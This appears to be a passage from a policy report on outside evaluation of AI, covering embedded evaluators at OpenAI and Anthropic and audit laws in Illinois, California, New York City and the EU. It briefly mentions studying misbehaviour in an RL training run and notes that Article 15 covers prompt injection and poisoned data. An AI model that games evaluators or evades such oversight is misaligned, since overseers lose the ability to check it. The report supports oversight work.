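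The work is also narrow in scope. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which the model learns from rewards. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. The commentator thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A customer might assume that an embedded evaluator does this.

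Anthropic's arrangements have weaknesses too. It named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has opposed this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Anthropic also reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators that are new to it, so its promise of no veto does not cover all evaluators.

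METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation. It still depends on the companies for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in their report that they knew a harsh account could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of access would not have had to weigh the risk of losing future invitations.

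## Illinois, California, New York City and the EU: laws that require outside checks

METR and Apollo Research see only what a developer agrees to show them. A law can require developers to give outsiders access, and from 2028 Illinois will be the first US state to do this for frontier AI. California has written rules for auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since 2023, and the EU lets most providers of high-risk AI assess themselves. None of these laws requires the bank to let an outsider test its chatbot.

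| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York City Local Law 144 | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces a check | Large developers of frontier models | Only companies that choose to | Employers that use certain hiring tools | Providers of the systems |
| Against what | The act and the developer's own safety framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | Selection rates by sex and race, with no pass mark | The act's requirements, including accuracy and cybersecurity |
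| Who checks | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A registered auditor, which the state may also designate as expert | Someone who had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body |
| Who pays | The developer | The client | The employer or the tool's vendor | The provider |
| Who sees the result | The public and the state, with redactions | The client | The public, in summary | Regulators; the public sees a database entry for most listed uses |
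| Start | 1 January 2028 | Criteria by January 2028, registration from January 2029 | July 2023 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Illinois: an annual audit of frontier developers

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July 2026. Companies must hire an auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and their revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), most of the act follows laws in California and New York, but neither of those laws requires an audit.

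The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on safety frameworks. A developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it will identify dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it will apply and how it will protect unreleased weights. The act is about catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. So the auditor would not normally check whether a chatbot reveals customers' balances.

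The developer writes the framework, and the act sets no limit on how much risk the developer may accept. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a developer that set a lax target and met it could pass. The act also does not require the auditor to test a model, so an auditor might comply by examining only documents and internal controls. The auditor's report has to describe the method, so readers should at least learn whether anyone ran a test.

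Illinois has no licence or register for these auditors. A firm needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting specialists in frontier-model safety. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest". It clearly excludes a firm that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it excludes a business partner, such as Accenture in Anthropic's case.

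The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This right is the main improvement over the laboratories' voluntary arrangements. The developer can still require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and can restrict notes and copies.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer must also describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. Under the act, officials who request access to the report also get a redacted version, so they may be unable to check whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

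A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the published report will probably be a stronger incentive than the penalty.

### California: rules for auditors without a duty to hire one

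Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. The first deals with "independent verification organisations", auditors the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and application rules. It sets no deadline for the first designation and states that no developer or user of AI has to hire one of these organisations.

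Applicants propose their benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether they qualify. An earlier version would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law leaves much more to the auditors. The agency will be able to suspend or remove an auditor for reasons such as a conflict of interest, a misleading report or a security lapse.

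The legislature also removed the bill's most controversial part, a legal shield for companies that passed:

1. At first, a developer sued over an injury or property damage would have had an affirmative defence if a state-approved body had certified its model. It could have escaped liability even if the model had caused the harm.
2. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The injured person could still have won, but would have needed evidence to overcome the presumption.
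3. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A court can consider it and give a weak one little weight.

The legal protection would have been valuable to developers. In April 2025, the law firm Pillsbury wrote that certification could become "a strategic asset that delivers legal protection and reputational advantage".

The second law covers auditors in general. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must list their certifications, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about their accuracy. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law does not require auditors to pass a test before registering, so a registration number does not show a bank that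 an auditor is skilled. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that a 2025 version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

The independence rules are more detailed than Illinois's. An auditor must refuse the work if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It also may not evaluate a system or control it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. Cisco therefore could not carry out a covered audit of a firewall it ran for the bank.

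Other rules are looser. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor could therefore join a client days after giving it a favourable report. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

The auditor's report must describe its limitations, including any gaps in access. Customers would find this information useful, but the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require the client to publish it.

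Both laws define a covered audit narrowly. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined it as a check on whether an AI system met minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements under state law. The final version defines it as a check on the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. Because the definition now focuses more on how a company manages a product than on how the product performs, a laboratory that only compares firewalls' detection rates, as SecureIQLab plans to do, would probably not need to register.

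### New York City: a mandate with a record

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group rate. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. US employment specialists often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might then be sued for discrimination.

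For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found audits for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices for 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer uses no such tool, has decided its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. Most tools may be that good, but employers with worse results could also have stopped using the tool or concluded that the law did not apply. Commissioned tests of AI firewalls raise the same doubt, because bad results may go unpublished.

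The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 and concluded that it was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city's consumer protection department had found one.

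Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list other faults, including inconsistent handling of complaints, inadequate reviews of the bias audits and little effort to look for violations. Relying on complaints was always likely to fail because applicants rarely know what software rejected them. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

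Illinois should avoid part of this problem because its law covers only a few very large companies, identified by revenue and computing power. Those criteria are less open to interpretation than whether a tool "substantially assists" a manager. But the attorney general's staff will need enough expertise to recognise a superficial audit.

### The EU: self-assessment for most high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in areas such as education, employment, credit, border control and policing. For most of them, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the act, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. If the bank built a model to score loan applicants, it could do all this without an outside assessor. The chatbot that explains fees is not high-risk, though customers must be told they are talking to a machine unless that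 is obvious.

EU law requires an outside body to assess two groups of AI systems. The first is biometric systems, such as face recognition, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. The second is AI in products that already need an outside assessment under other EU law, as some lifts and toys do. The product's assessment then also covers the AI.

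National authorities designate these outside bodies, known as notified bodies, and check their competence and independence, much as accreditation bodies do under ISO/IEC 17065. The provider chooses and pays the notified body. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own, so the procedure is more demanding than a document audit. Its certificate for a listed use lasts up to four years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

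Article 15 is the part of the act closest to what validation engines and AI firewalls do. High-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. They must also protect the system against outsiders who try to change its behaviour, where appropriate with measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidential information. Prompt injection fits this description, although the article does not use the term. The article does not specify a detection rate or number of attacks, so a provider that assesses itself decides what is appropriate and whether it has achieved it.

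Harmonised standards are meant to fill in these details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The work is well behind schedule. The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025, but the draft on quality management only went out for public comment that October. A separate draft covers cybersecurity and will matter more for AI firewalls. If no harmonised standard or Commission specification is available when the duties start, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body, while most other providers will assess themselves against the general wording of the act.

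The delay was one reason for postponing the duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses (originally August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027).

General-purpose models, such as the one the bank rents, have separate rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself if a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that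 Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June.

In this arrangement, unlike in Illinois, the developer does not choose the evaluator. But the Commission decides when to evaluate, so a model could go years without an evaluation. An annual audit by a firm the Commission chose would combine the strengths of both systems, but neither law provides for one.

### AI firewalls and vendors' reports

None of these laws mentions AI firewalls, and a vendor's validation report is not sufficient proof of compliance under any of them. A report from Cisco's engine could still be part of the evidence. Under the EU act, a high-risk system's technical documentation must include signed and dated test reports, and a provider could add the vendor's report to these. In Illinois, a developer could show the report to its auditor, who would decide how much weight to give it. In California, a covered audit might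 include the firewall if a company needed it to comply with a state privacy law.

New York City's rules are stricter about who does the audit. The vendor of a hiring tool can't audit its own product, but it can pay an independent auditor and share the result with employers. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on an audit based on other companies' data only if it also gave the auditor its own. A similar data requirement would suit AI firewalls, because their error rates also depend on the customer's traffic.

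Under the EU act, a high-risk system with a certificate from an official European cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. A vendor's badge or a commercial laboratory's score does not create this presumption.

### Private auditors and the companies that pay them

The main arguments for private auditors are expertise and speed. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and governments struggle to match what AI companies pay them. A private firm can also update its tests much faster than a legislature can change a law. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to audited financial statements and said businesses would not work without such statements.

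California's law has no equivalent of the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors check against, or of the public board that the US created after Enron's collapse to inspect the auditors of listed companies. At the same hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature because AI auditing had no objective standards, and warned that a registry without them would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The Chamber represents businesses that might face audits, but ISO and CEN have not finished their standards, which supports its point. The lack of standards is a weaker argument against registration itself, since a register at least shows who is selling audits and gives people somewhere to report misconduct.

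Fees are a more lasting problem. Illinois bans payments that depend on the audit's result, as does California for its designated organisations, but a dissatisfied developer can hire another auditor the following year. An auditor that earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for a decade has $20 million at stake, even if no single payment depends on its findings.

Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor, and that regulators can improve the arrangement. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories,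 the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team check some readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. A chimney reading is easier to check than a judgement about a safety framework, but a state could still assign AI auditors and have a second firm repeat some of their work.

Paying from a central fund would also help non-profit evaluators. The Next Web points out that OpenAI gave METR free credits for the Hugging Face investigation, and that METR used them on a model from the same family as the agents under investigation. METR had little choice, because analysing that much material was expensive and nobody else was paying.

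Companies can also influence the rules that auditors apply. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know how the systems work, but their employers would all benefit from an easy standard. Supporters of private verification also have a stake. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations, as the bill's source.

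Legal immunity would have made these problems worse. Suppose one verifier's test catches 90% of dangerous faults and costs $5 million, while another's catches 30% and costs $500,000. If both certificates gave the same protection in court, developers would have a strong incentive to buy the cheaper one, and the stricter verifier would lose customers until it relaxed its test. A state could prevent this only by measuring how good the tests were, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

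SB 813 as enacted gives developers little reason to hire a verifier. Supporters of a liability shield can fairly object that companies need some reward for volunteering, especially since an audit that finds faults could be used against them in court. Requiring audits, as Illinois does, solves this problem without taking away an injured person's claim.

The federal government could eventually replace the state rules. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal audits and reporting duties are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", which would require large developers to hire auditors that the federal government licenses and oversees. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

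For now, there is only a voluntary federal agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It could bring outside auditors into these companies before the Illinois duty begins in 2028. But because the accord is voluntary, no court could make a company hire a new auditor if it dismissed one after a bad report.
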